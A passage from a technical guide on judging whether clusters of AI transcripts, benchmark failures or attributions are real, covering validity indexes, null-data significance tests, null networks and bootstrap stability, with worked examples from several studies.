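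A ball of points inside a ring shows how much the choice of index matters. Suppose 100 points fill a ball of radius 1 and 400 points lie on a ring of radius 10 around it. A point on the ring is on average 12.7 units from the other ring points but 10 from the points in the ball, so its silhouette is −0.21. Separating the ball from the ring gives a mean silhouette of about 0.01, while cutting both shapes in half with a straight line gives about 0.30. DBCV ranks the two clusterings in the opposite order, giving about 0.8 for the ball and ring and a strongly negative value for the halves.

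### A good score for data without clusters

A common rule of thumb is that a mean silhouette above 0.5 indicates reasonable structure and one above 0.7 strong structure. But data with no clusters can pass the lower threshold. If an algorithm splits a large number of points spread evenly along a line at the midpoint, the mean silhouette is about 0.63.

Let $x$ be a point's distance from the cut, between 0 and 1. Its average distance to the points in its own half is

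$$a = \frac{x^2 + (1-x)^2}{2} = x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

The middle of the other half is $\tfrac{1}{2}$ beyond the cut, so $b = x + \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is never smaller than $a$, which gives

$$s(x) = \frac{b-a}{b} = \frac{2x - x^2}{x + \frac{1}{2}} .$$

The silhouette is 0 at the cut, rises to about 0.76 and is 0.67 at the far end. Averaging over the half gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{2x - x^2}{x + \frac{1}{2}}\,dx = \int_0^1 \left( \tfrac{5}{2} - x - \frac{5/4}{x + \frac{1}{2}} \right) dx = 2 - \tfrac{5}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.63 .$$

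The length of the line does not affect this value, because stretching the line multiplies $a$ and $b$ by the same factor. K-means could therefore reach this value by splitting a continuum of transcripts in half.

The silhouette can also be close to zero when the clusters are real. Suppose two groups in 1,000 dimensions have centers 10 units apart and random noise with a standard deviation of one unit in each dimension. On the line through the centers, the groups are ten standard deviations apart and hardly overlap. But two members of the same group are about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 44.7$ units apart and two members of different groups about $\sqrt{2100} \approx 45.8$, so the silhouette is only 0.02. Because data with no clusters can score 0.63, the silhouette has no fixed passing score, though it is useful for comparing clusterings of the same data in the same representation.

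This also affects how to read a low result. *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to help solve SAT problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The model chose which variable to split the problem on and wrote a short explanation. To see whether the explanations fell into distinct kinds of reasoning, the researchers clustered 2,000 of them. They masked the numbers so that explanations of the same problem would not group together, reduced the word frequencies to 50 dimensions, and ran k-means with 3 to 10 clusters.

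Erata and colleagues got their best silhouette score, 0.088, with ten clusters. They called this score very weak and concluded that the explanations did not separate cleanly. The clusters followed recurring vocabulary, such as "clause frequency". The best score also came at the top of the range they tried, which is a bad sign because eleven or twelve clusters might have scored higher.

The low number doesn't prove that the model lacks distinct strategies, and the researchers didn't claim it did. Their report is a good example of how to present a weak clustering. They had also used a language model to sort explanations into known strategies, and after the weak result they advised treating the count for each strategy as a coarse description. They based their main claims about behavior on the variables the model actually chose.

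### Choosing the number of clusters

The oldest way to choose $k$ is the elbow method. The analyst plots $W$, the squared distance left inside the clusters, against $k$ and looks for the bend where adding another cluster stops reducing $W$ by much. With the best clustering at each $k$, $W$ always falls as $k$ rises and reaches zero when every item has its own cluster, so its minimum can't be used to choose $k$. The analyst has to judge where the bend is, and a bend can appear even when the data has no clusters.

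Here are the results for 1,000 points spread evenly on a line and cut into $k$ equal pieces:

| $k$ | $W$, as a share of its value at $k = 1$ | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz | Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 0.63 | 2,990 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.59 | 3,990 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.57 | 4,980 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.54 | 10,890 | 0.5 |

$W$ falls as $1/k^2$, so its plot has a convincing bend at two or three clusters. The silhouette is highest at two clusters but is still above 0.5 at ten. Calinski–Harabasz is approximately $(k+1)(n-k)$, which keeps rising until there are about 500 clusters of two points each. Davies–Bouldin doesn't change, because the widths of the clusters and the gaps between their centers shrink in proportion.

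The silhouette, Davies–Bouldin and Calinski–Harabasz indexes are all undefined for $k = 1$. The first two need a second cluster to compare with, and Calinski–Harabasz would divide by zero. An analyst who picks the $k$ with the best index value therefore cannot conclude that the data have no clusters. The gap statistic, which compares the data with null data, allows that conclusion. Other analysts choose the $k$ whose clusters are most stable.

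Often no single number of clusters is best. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, clustered 30,000 short Twitter biographies with every $k$ from 1 to 20 and traced how people moved between clusters as $k$ rose. They note that measures of compactness tend to favor many clusters while measures of separation tend to favor few, and they treat the choice as a balance between detail and simplicity. A $k$ chosen this way is good enough for dividing up material to read, but it doesn't justify claiming that a model has, say, seven failure modes.

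Jon Kleinberg (2002) proved that no clustering method can meet three requirements at once. Scale invariance requires that multiplying all distances by a constant leave the clusters unchanged. Richness requires that every possible grouping be the result for some set of distances. Consistency requires that the clusters stay the same when distances within them shrink and distances between them grow. People sometimes cite this theorem as proof that no clustering method can be satisfactory.

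Richness, consistency and scale invariance contradict each other. Richness requires that for some set of distances, the method puts every item in its own cluster. All of those distances are between clusters, so by consistency the method gives the same result if any of them increase. Multiplying any other set of distances by a large enough constant makes them all larger than these, and by scale invariance this doesn't change the clustering. The method must therefore put every item in its own cluster for every dataset, which violates richness.

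The proof needs richness to cover the grouping that puts each item in its own cluster. If the user fixes $k$ below the number of items, and richness covers only groupings into $k$ clusters, a method can meet all three requirements. Single linkage does, by repeatedly merging the two closest clusters until $k$ remain. So the theorem is a good reason to be suspicious of fully automatic choices of $k$, but it doesn't show that clustering can't work.

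### How often the indexes find the best clustering

*Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025) tested 26 indexes on 16,177 new artificial datasets with known groups. The datasets had 2 to 50 groups in 2 to 200 dimensions, and many had overlapping groups or noise. Eight clustering algorithms produced the candidate clusterings. In one test, all the candidates for a dataset had the same number of clusters, and the researchers recorded how often each index gave its best score to the candidate that best matched the true groups.

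| Index | Correct $k$ | $k$ 30% too low | $k$ 30% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-biserial | 59.7% | 54.4% | 31.9% |
| Wemmert–Gançarski | 56.6% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Silhouette | 55.5% | 34.0% | 38.7% |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 53.8% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| DBCV | 50.9% | 20.6% | 41.0% |
| Davies–Bouldin | 28.6% | 7.9% | 27.9% |

The point-biserial index is the correlation between the distance between two items and whether they are in different clusters. The Wemmert–Gançarski index compares each item's distance to its own cluster's center with its distance to the nearest other center. Success rates were similar when the candidate clusterings had different numbers of clusters.

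Davies–Bouldin did better in an earlier comparison of 30 indexes. *An extensive comparative study of cluster validity indices* (Arbelaitz, Gurrutxaga and colleagues, 2013) placed a variant of it among the best, along with the silhouette and Calinski–Harabasz. The datasets in that study had fewer groups, which may partly explain the difference. The silhouette did well in both comparisons and is a reasonable default for compact clusters. I would not rely on Davies–Bouldin alone.

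 The newer comparison gives enough reason for caution.

Even the best index missed the best clustering in two cases out of five, even though Simpson and colleagues left out every case in which no candidate came reasonably close to the true groups. All of their datasets contained real groups, so the results don't show how the indexes perform on data without any. They also found that an index can look good for the wrong reason. On one dataset, the Ratkowsky–Lance index had a correlation of 0.93 with the true quality of the candidates, although it mostly just fell as the number of clusters rose.

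### Why agreement between indexes can mislead

Any one index is often wrong, but computing several and checking whether they agree also has a problem, which an informal experiment on the language model DeepSeek v3 illustrates. The experimenter was looking for "attractor states", patterns that a model's responses tend to settle into. After each of 1,000 long conversations from a public dataset, the experimenter asked the model which part of it felt "most alive", embedded the answers, and reduced the embeddings to 50 dimensions with UMAP.

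Four criteria then each gave five clusters: the silhouette score, the Davies–Bouldin index, DBSCAN (a density-based algorithm that finds its own number of clusters), and a Gaussian mixture fit score that penalizes each extra component. The experimenter took this agreement as a tentative sign that the clusters were real.

All four criteria were computed on the same UMAP output, and if that output has five clumps, any sensible criterion will give five. Their agreement is therefore less surprising than it would be if each were an independent random pick from 2 to 10, when all four would match only once in $9^3 = 729$ tries. It is good evidence that the clumps in the output don't depend on the choice of index, but very weak evidence that the original embeddings contain five groups, and even weaker evidence that the model has five states.

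A simpler explanation for at least some of the clusters may be that they largely reflect what people had been talking about. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and one cluster consisted of "sensual" answers. A simple classifier given only the conversation's embedding predicted the answer's cluster fairly well, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Computing the indexes on the original embeddings would test the effect of UMAP. Asking the model a differently worded question, as a reader of the experiment suggested, would test the effect of the prompt.

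### Using separability to decide what to read first

An index can still save work when there are too many clusterings to inspect. Anders and colleagues needed one for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, because nobody could examine the eigenvalues for every class by eye. Their extended version of SpRAy ranks the classes by how well their heatmap clusters separate.

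For each class, it takes the coordinates that spectral clustering produces and clusters them in several ways, for example with different numbers of clusters. For each clustering it computes two matrices, $S_b$ for the scatter of the cluster centers around the overall center and $S_w$ for the scatter of items around their own centers. Fisher discriminant analysis then finds the directions $v$ in which the ratio

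$$\frac{v^\top S_b v}{v^\top S_w v}$$

is largest, and this gives a separability score $R$. The class's score $\tau$ is the average of $R$ over all the clusterings, which avoids having to choose one $k$.

Anders and colleagues checked the ranking by inspecting the 20 highest-ranked classes, the 20 lowest-ranked and 63 random ones for suspicious cues themselves. Among the highest 20, a high $\tau$ was a strong indicator of a suspicious cue. In the other two sets, the ranking did about as well as guessing, and some of the lowest-ranked classes contained suspicious cues too.

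$\tau$ also failed to reveal some cues in a test where researchers planted them. For each of the ten handwritten digits, the researchers colored a fifth of that digit's images and trained a network on the result. The network trained with colored eights had a $\tau$ close to zero, but it had apparently learned the color, since it often mistook other digits for eights when the researchers colored every test image.

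The most separable cluster isn't necessarily the problematic one either. For the class "swimming trunks", the two most separable of 32 clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The suspicious cluster, in which the network was responding to men's bare upper bodies, came third. An auditor who read only the top cluster would have missed it, so it makes sense to read several clusters from each class, in order of separability.

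## Comparing with data that contain no clusters

A silhouette of 0.3 is hard to interpret alone. An analyst can compare it with the score the same pipeline gets on null data, which resemble the real data in the ways the analyst thinks matter but contain no clusters. If the pipeline scores about as well on the null data as on the real transcripts, its score is no evidence that the transcripts contain clusters.

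### The procedure

Hennig and Lin (2015), in *Flexible parametric bootstrap for testing homogeneity against clustering*, describe a general version of this test:

1. Decide what "no clusters" means for these data, and write a program that generates such data.
2. Generate $B$ null datasets, each with as many items as the real one.
3. Run the whole pipeline on every null dataset, including the dimension reduction, the clustering and the choice of $k$, and record the score.
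4. Compute
$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as good as the real one}}{B + 1} .$$

If 3 of 99 null datasets score at least as well as the real data, $p = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04$. The 1 is added to include the real dataset, so $B$ null datasets give $B + 1$ results. If the real data also had no clusters, their score would be equally likely to take any rank among those results, so it would come first with probability $1/(B + 1)$. Without the added 1, $p$ could be exactly zero, which no finite number of simulations can justify.

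Analysts are most likely to take shortcuts in step 3. If an auditor tries every $k$ from 2 to 10 and reports the best silhouette, the real data have had nine chances to score well, so each null dataset needs nine chances too. Hennig and Lin show how much this matters using the methadone doses that 314 patients in Taiwan took over 180 days. They scored the stability of the clusters for every $k$ from 2 to 20. With one of their three clustering methods, the real data looked significantly better than the null data at several values of $k$ between 5 and 10. When they combined the results across all values of $k$, for both the real data and every null dataset, $p$ was 0.475.

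The null data also have to go in at the start of the pipeline. Hennig and Lin give the example of 80 snail species on 34 Aegean islands. Their pipeline turned each species' list of islands into a point in four dimensions and then clustered the points. Eight clusters looked highly significant compared with null points drawn in those four dimensions. But the points could clump without any distinct groups of species, because neighboring islands tend to share species and some islands have more species than others. Null points drawn directly in four dimensions can't reproduce that effect.

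### What different null data keep

The choice of null data determines what counts as a cluster. The table compares four common choices on two datasets that have no clusters. One contains six test scores from a single bell curve, with correlations of 0.5 between them, as in the simulation by Pinto and colleagues. The other contains points spread evenly along a line. For very large samples, the table shows the share of the total squared distance that remains inside the clusters after k-means splits the data in two, so lower is better.

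| Null data | What they keep | Correlated scores (real value 0.63) | Even line (real value 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform box | Each feature's range | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Uniform box turned to fit the principal components | The range along each component | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Single Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions | Averages, variances and correlations | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Shuffled columns | Each feature's exact distribution | 0.89 | 0.25 |

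A null value well above the real one produces a false alarm. The plain box and the shuffled columns don't keep the correlations, so they would make two halves of a single bell curve look like a significant finding. The Gaussian would do the same for the even line. Shuffling can also hide real clusters, because a gap in the values of a single feature remains in the null data.

Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, fit a more flexible null, a smooth distribution that has one peak but need not be Gaussian. This helps when the data are skewed but not clustered, because skew alone is enough to reject a Gaussian null.

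Hennig and Lin argue that analysts should build null data for each problem, keeping every kind of structure they would not call clustering. Their survey of 17,430 Americans included 7,434 people with no savings, a spike that no smooth curve reproduces. They reasoned that even a classless society could contain many people who spend everything they earn, so they put the spike into the null data. Two clusters gave the highest silhouette, but the null data scored about as high with two. Three and eight clusters each scored about 4.5 standard deviations above the null average, and the overall $p$ was 1/501, the smallest value that 500 null datasets allow. The survey therefore had structure beyond the null model, but choosing the highest silhouette would have given the wrong number of clusters.

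Null transcripts are hard to generate, so an auditor usually has to start from the embeddings. The auditor can keep the 50 or so leading principal components, fit a Gaussian to them, and run the rest of the pipeline on data drawn from it. If the embedding model gives every vector the same length, the null vectors need to be rescaled to that length too. A low $p$ then shows that the embeddings do not form one smooth cloud, but differences in topic alone could explain that.

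### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, built a comparison with null data into the choice of $k$. Let $W_k$ be the squared distance left inside the clusters when there are $k$ of them. The gap statistic is

$$\text{Gap}(k) = E^*[\log W_k] - \log W_k ,$$

where $E^*$ is the average over null datasets, usually drawn from one of the two boxes. The rule chooses the smallest $k$ for which

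$$\text{Gap}(k) \ge \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1} ,$$

where $s_{k+1}$ is the standard error from the simulations. In other words, it stops as soon as another cluster fails to raise the gap by more than simulation noise, even if that happens at $k = 1$.

When points are spread evenly on a line, null data drawn from the same range produce the same bend in the elbow plot. The gap is therefore about zero for every $k$, and the rule gives one cluster. If the points instead fill only the first and last tenths of the line, the gaps for one, two and three clusters are −0.89, 3.22 and 2.88, and the rule gives two.

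Sources disagree about which box to use. *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) uses the plain box, on the grounds that it often performs better. The turned box is safer for behavior clusters because their features are nearly always correlated. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites earlier reports that the gap statistic tends to find too many clusters and can fail when clusters differ in density.

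### SigClust

SigClust, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2008, tests a single split into two clusters. Its cluster index, the measure in the table above, is the share of squared distance left inside the two clusters. SigClust fits one Gaussian to the data, draws perhaps 1,000 datasets from it and splits each with k-means, as *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) explains. The $p$-value is the share of simulated indexes below the real one. Rotating or shifting the data doesn't change the index, so the simulation only needs the variance along each principal component. Those variances are hard to estimate when there are more dimensions than items, and *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) deals with that case.

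SigClust defines a cluster as a set of items from one Gaussian, so a low $p$ means only that the data are not one Gaussian. Points spread evenly over a square have a lower index (about 0.63) than a round two-dimensional Gaussian (0.68), so with enough points SigClust will report clusters in the square.

It can also miss a small group that is obviously there. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts lie eight standard deviations from the rest along one of 20 dimensions. Splitting them off gives an index of 0.97, because they account for little of the total variation. A Gaussian with the same variances, cut in half, gives 0.95, so the real group looks less clustered than the null data. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) likewise reports that conventional SigClust cannot validate a split between outliers and everything else. This is a serious weakness for audits, which often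 look for rare behaviors.

### ElbowSig and the false-positive rates

Pérez-Reche (2026), in *The elbow statistic*, turned the elbow method into a test called ElbowSig. It compares how much the last added cluster helped with how much the next one would help:

$$\delta_k = \frac{W_{k-1} - W_k}{W_k - W_{k+1}} - 1 .$$

For the evenly spread line, $\delta_2 = 4.4$, which is about the same as for null data even though it looks like a clear elbow. For the two groups at the ends of the line, $\delta_2 = 647$. ElbowSig computes a separate $p$ for every $k$, so it can report structure at several levels of detail. An optional adjustment limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

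Pérez-Reche then ran the methods on data without clusters. The table shows how many datasets out of 100 each method reported as having clusters. The null data came from the plain box for the uniform datasets and from the turned box for the Gaussian ones. SigClust was the exception and always used its own Gaussian.

| Data without clusters | ElbowSig, unadjusted | ElbowSig, adjusted | Gap, original rule | Gap, largest value | SigClust |
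|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 2 dimensions | 22 | 3 | 1 | 89 | 73 |
| Gaussian, 2 dimensions | 18 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Uniform, 20 dimensions | 28 | 9 | 0 | 55 | 9 |
| Gaussian, 20 dimensions | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The two gap columns differ only in how they pick $k$. Many analysts skip the stopping rule and take the $k$ with the largest gap, which removes most of the protection against finding false clusters in uniform data. SigClust did well on Gaussian data but badly on the uniform square, as expected, because it defines a cluster as data from a single Gaussian. Its error rate on uniform data fell in 20 dimensions, where a uniform cloud and a Gaussian one have almost the same cluster index.

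The adjusted version of ElbowSig was meant to keep false positives near 5 in 100, but they reached 9 in one row, and 10 for two-dimensional Gaussian data when the null data came from the plain box. This may be partly because its formula for $p$ leaves out the added 1. Pérez-Reche's other simulations used 200 null datasets. With that number and nine values of $k$, the smallest $p$ must be below about 0.0056 to pass. Without the added 1, a result passes even if one null dataset gives a stronger result, which roughly doubles the chance of a false positive.

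The simulations show a fairly small difference between the original gap rule and ElbowSig when real groups overlap, although Pérez-Reche describes the gap rule as much weaker in that case. With three strongly overlapping groups in five dimensions, the gap rule found three clusters in 69 of 100 datasets and found none in 14. ElbowSig flagged three clusters in 77 datasets, or in 69 after adjustment. The original gap rule is a reasonable first test for compact clusters, but these datasets were much smaller and simpler than most collections of transcripts.

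### Two tests that are too easy to pass

Some reports compare their clusters with random assignments. The analyst randomly assigns the items to groups of the same sizes as the clusters, computes the silhouette, and repeats this 1,000 times. Real clusters should score higher than the random groups, but k-means output will too, even on data with no clusters. Cutting the evenly spread line in half gives a silhouette of 0.63, while random halves of the same points give about zero, so the line would pass this test every time, with $p = 1/1001$.

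Comparing k-means clusters with random assignments of the same points is unfair because k-means fits its assignment to those points. Random assignments are a good baseline only when the groups were chosen without using the embeddings. For example, an auditor can use them to test whether transcripts from two prompt templates differ, because the templates determine the groups.

A less obvious version keeps the assignments from the real data and shuffles the data instead. An item's features then have nothing to do with its cluster, so the assignments are effectively random again. With many clusters, the null silhouette will usually be below zero, because it compares an item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. If an item is about equally far from all of 23 clusters, the nearest of the other 22 is likely to be closer than its own.

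### FailureScope's test

In *FailureScope*, Saban applied the second kind of test to the 1,253 benchmark tasks in the 18-model dataset that at least one of four leading models had failed. The pipeline combined the results on these tasks with a lightly weighted text embedding, reduced them to 30 dimensions with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN. Saban then kept the cluster assignments fixed, shuffled each model's results across tasks and recomputed the silhouette. The real value was 0.140, while the average over 1,000 shuffles was −0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.011. No shuffle came close to the real value, so $p$ was below 0.001.

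The test compares clusters that UMAP and HDBSCAN fitted to the real data with clusters that were not fitted to the shuffled data, so data without clusters could have produced much the same result. Saban says that rerunning both algorithms 1,000 times would have taken up most of the experimental budget without changing the conclusion. But reruns were needed to test whether the conclusion would change, and 20 would have been enough to reach $p = 1/21 \approx 0.048$.

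The test also used slightly different clusters from the published ones. Its run produced 23 clusters with a silhouette score of 0.140, while the main results report 25 clusters and a score of 0.119. Saban attributes the difference to HDBSCAN's sensitivity to random seeds, but UMAP, which runs before HDBSCAN, seems at least as likely a source.

Another problem is how Saban chose the weight of the text embedding. The paper says the choice was based on the silhouette, but a weight of 0.3 gave 0.28, more than twice the 0.119 at the chosen weight of 0.1. Preferring 0.1 is sensible because it left only 3.0% of tasks unclustered instead of 23.7%. But that means the weight was chosen by some other rule, and a full null test would have to apply that rule to every shuffled dataset.

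Saban's test shows that the assignments are related to the pass/fail results and that the models' failures are not independent of one another, but it doesn't show that there are distinct kinds of failure. Suppose task difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each of five models fails a task with a probability equal to that task's difficulty. All five would fail $\int_0^1 d^5\,\mathrm{d}d = 1/6$ of the tasks, compared with 1/32 if their failures were independent. Shuffling the columns destroys this agreement, even though the tasks differ only in difficulty.

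The missing results are also a problem. Twelve of the models lack results on three benchmarks, which contain 626 of the 1,253 tasks by Saban's counts, and those tasks share the same filled-in averages. Shuffling each column scatters the averages and breaks up any groups they formed. A better null would leave every missing entry in place and shuffle only within each benchmark, much as Hennig and Lin copied whole patterns of missed days from real methadone patients. It should also preserve how hard each task is, and the pipeline should run again on every shuffled copy.

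FailureScope reports other evidence that the clusters are useful. Saban held out one model and picked 50 tasks for it by cluster. These tasks recovered the order of that model's weak clusters with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.64 for tasks picked by benchmark and 0.34 for 50 random tasks. This supports using the clusters to plan an evaluation, but the measure treats the clusters as given, so it can't show that they are distinct kinds of failure.

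### Rerunning the pipeline on Inka cords

Rerunning the full pipeline can reverse the conclusion. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (Contreras, 2026) clustered 619 khipus, the knotted cords that the Inka Empire used to keep records. Its pipeline, which was similar to FailureScope's, described each khipu with 27 features, reduced them with UMAP and clustered the result with HDBSCAN. The three clusters it found had a high silhouette score of 0.817 on the UMAP output, but only 0.062 on the original features.

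Contreras ran the same pipeline on 1,000 datasets with shuffled columns. Measured on the original features, the resulting clusters had an average silhouette of 0.259, compared with 0.062 for the real data ($p$ = 0.949). So UMAP and HDBSCAN usually produced better-separated clusters from shuffled khipu data than from the real data.

The same clusters looked significant ($p = 0.036$) against another 1,000 null datasets drawn from a Gaussian. Many khipu features are mostly zeros, partly because the pipeline filled missing values with zero, and a Gaussian has no such spike at zero. Contreras concludes that the significant result came from these spikes, not from clusters. Someone who had run only the Gaussian test could easily have published a typology of khipus. An earlier version of the paper interpreted the clusters as types, but Contreras has withdrawn that interpretation.

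The clusters followed how catalogers had recorded each cord's twist direction. A small decision tree using only measures of record completeness predicted the right cluster for 91.4% of khipus, compared with 71.6% for always guessing the largest cluster. One subset of 467 khipus did cluster better than the shuffled data ($p = 0.009$), but the result disappeared when Contreras removed 37 records uploaded from a single account.

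A companion study of 650 khipus from another database, which Contreras (2026) also titled *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, found four clusters that did no better than Gaussian null data ($p = 0.45$, from only 20 simulations). For the 369 khipus that one researcher had cataloged, the same code gave $p = 0.06$ on one machine and $p = 0.00$ on another. The second figure came from 30 simulations, so with the added 1 it should be about 0.03. Contreras ruled out different software versions as the cause, suspects that UMAP's parallel computation varies between machines even with a fixed seed, and therefore doesn't count the result as evidence either way. Repeating the test on a second machine is an easy precaution when $p$ is close to the threshold.

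### Randomizing the network instead of the data

When the items come from inside a model, such as attributions or activations, the analyst can also make a null version of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that doing so should become routine. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for testing so many locations at once found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

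The paper's test has the same form as the one for null data. The analyst applies the interpretability method to the trained network and measures how well the resulting explanation fits. The analyst then does the same for $B$ null networks and computes $p$ with the added 1. Several kinds of null network are available:

- **Fully random weights** keep the architecture and remove everything the network learned.
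- **Reinitialized blocks** randomize some layers and keep the rest, such as the embeddings of the input words. They show how much of a result was already present before those layers.
- **Rotated activations** keep all the distances between activations but mix the individual neurons together.
- **Partly trained checkpoints** show whether a result appears only late in training.

The paper's experiments use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. One set of probes learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model. These probes did far better than guessing at every layer. But probes trained on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT did so well that no layer of the real model was statistically distinguishable from the copies. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only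 the real model's middle layers beat the copies.

The other layers can still contain information about grammar and sentiment. A word's identity is a strong clue to both, and enough information about the word survives a pass through random layers for a probe to use. Guessing is too weak a baseline here for much the same reason that random assignments are too weak a baseline for clusters.

In a third experiment, a trained network passed the test. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160M. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers improved it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between the trained and random networks was very large compared with the noise. Most of the geographic information was already in the embeddings,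 but the trained layers added some.

Attributions need this check as much as probes do. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that heatmaps of the important pixels can still look plausible when the network's weights are random, probably because they partly trace the edges in the image. An auditor who clusters heatmaps can recompute them from a copy of the network with random weights and cluster them again. If the same groups appear, they come from the images or the attribution method rather than from what the network learned.

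Some null networks are useless for testing clusters. Rotating the activations leaves every distance unchanged, so k-means and the silhouette would give the same result each time and $p$ would always be 1. A language model with random weights writes gibberish, so any real transcripts will differ from its output. For transcripts, running another trained model on the same tasks and clustering its output in the same way is more informative. If a similar cluster appears, the tasks may be producing it, although both models could also share the behavior.

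The computation required is rarely a good reason to skip the test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that the formula for $p$ is valid for any number of null networks, and that 20 are enough to reach a $p$ below 0.05. None of them requires retraining, and several need at most one pass through the network.

### Objections to testing against null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as limiting the capacity of probes or adding random baselines, were statistical controls under other names. It is replying to the objection that bad explanations call for better methods, not more statistics. The reply seems right for clustering too, since a better algorithm would still need a comparison with data that contain no clusters to show that it had stopped finding groups in noise.

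Realists object that a network runs one particular algorithm, and that the aim is to find it. The paper accepts this as a possible aim but argues that the evidence often fits several explanations equally well. In its example, a network copies its input to two internal switches, A and B, and turns its output on if either switch is on. "The output comes through A" and "the output comes through B" both predict the output perfectly, and they are equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one. Turning on each switch separately while the input is off shows that both matter. Comparing each explanation with a null model would not have revealed this, since both are incomplete but would still beat a random network. Similarly, a significant clustering can be one of several that fit the data about equally well.

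Others would judge explanations by whether they are useful in practice. The paper largely agrees, but notes that without a null for comparison, impressive results on a measure of usefulness may also be due to chance. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. This would include using clusters only to decide which transcripts to read first.

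## Resampling the data and changing the settings

A null test checks whether the data have more structure than clusterless data would, but not whether the same clusters would return if the auditor had collected slightly different transcripts or picked another random seed. To measure stability, the auditor changes the data or a setting slightly, clusters again and compares the results. A cluster that repeatedly fails to return is a poor candidate for a strategy, though one that keeps returning may still be an artifact, because an algorithm can divide a smooth cloud of points in the same place every time.

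### Clustering again and comparing the results

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random subsample, for example 80% of the tasks. The bootstrap instead draws as many tasks as there were originally, with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them each time.
2. Run the whole pipeline on the subsample, including the dimension reduction and the choice of $k$.
3. Keep only the transcripts that appear in both the old clustering and the new one.
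4. Match each original cluster with the new cluster most similar to it.
5. Score the agreement, repeat about 100 times and average.

Von Luxburg (2010) notes in *Clustering stability* that choosing how much to change the data involves a trade-off. A very small subsample can destroy the structure the analyst is looking for, while a very large one gives the same clusters every time, whether or not they are real. With HDBSCAN, the minimum cluster size should shrink along with the data. An 80% subsample keeps only about 18 members of a 22-member cluster, so HDBSCAN would drop that cluster if the minimum stayed at 20.

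Suppose 20 transcripts appear in both clusterings. The original clusters are A, B and C, and the new ones are X, Y and Z:

| | X | Y | Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |

The adjusted Rand index works with pairs of transcripts. Let $T$ be the number of pairs that share a cluster both times, $R$ the number that share one in the original clustering, and $S$ the number that share one in the new clustering. A group of $m$ items contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so $T = 36 + 15 + 1 + 1 = 53$, $R = 45 + 15 + 6 = 66$ and $S = 36 + 36 + 1 = 73$. There are 190 pairs in total, so unrelated clusterings with these cluster sizes would share about $E = 66 \times 73 / 190 = 25.4$ pairs. The index is

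$$\frac{T - E}{\frac{1}{2}(R + S) - E} = \frac{53 - 25.4}{69.5 - 25.4} = 0.63 .$$

This single number does not show the large differences between the clusters. The Jaccard similarity scores each cluster separately, dividing the number of transcripts it shares with its best match by the number that appear in either cluster. A and X share 9 transcripts out of 10, for a similarity of 0.90. B and Y share 6 out of 9, or 0.67. C and its best match, Z, share 2 out of 4, or 0.50. An auditor who cares about C should report its score of 0.50 rather than the overall 0.63.

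### Hennig's bootstrap for single clusters

Hennig's method bootstraps the data 100 times and averages the Jaccard similarity of each original cluster to its best match. R Documentation's *Clusterwise cluster stability assessment by resampling*, the manual page for Hennig's own software, gives guidelines for the average:

| Mean Jaccard similarity | Customary reading |
|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Highly stable |
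| 0.75 to 0.85 | Stable |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | Perhaps a pattern, but it is doubtful which items belong |
| Below 0.6 | Not to be trusted |

The software also counts the runs in which a cluster "dissolved", meaning that its similarity was 0.5 or less. According to R Documentation, this is the cutoff with some theoretical justification. A cutoff of 0.5 makes sense for two reasons. If a cluster's similarity to a new cluster is above 0.5, more than half of its members are in that new cluster, so no other new cluster can match it as closely. If two clusters merge, the smaller one makes up at most half of the result, so it always counts as dissolved. The other cutoffs are rules of thumb, so there is little reason to treat 0.74 and 0.76 differently.

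The average can also be misleading. A cluster that reappears intact in three of four runs and disappears in the fourth averages 0.75, as does one that loses a quarter of its members in every run. The first probably depends on a few items that some samples leave out, while the second has an unclear boundary. We can distinguish the two cases by counting the runs in which the cluster dissolves.

### Resampling tasks instead of responses

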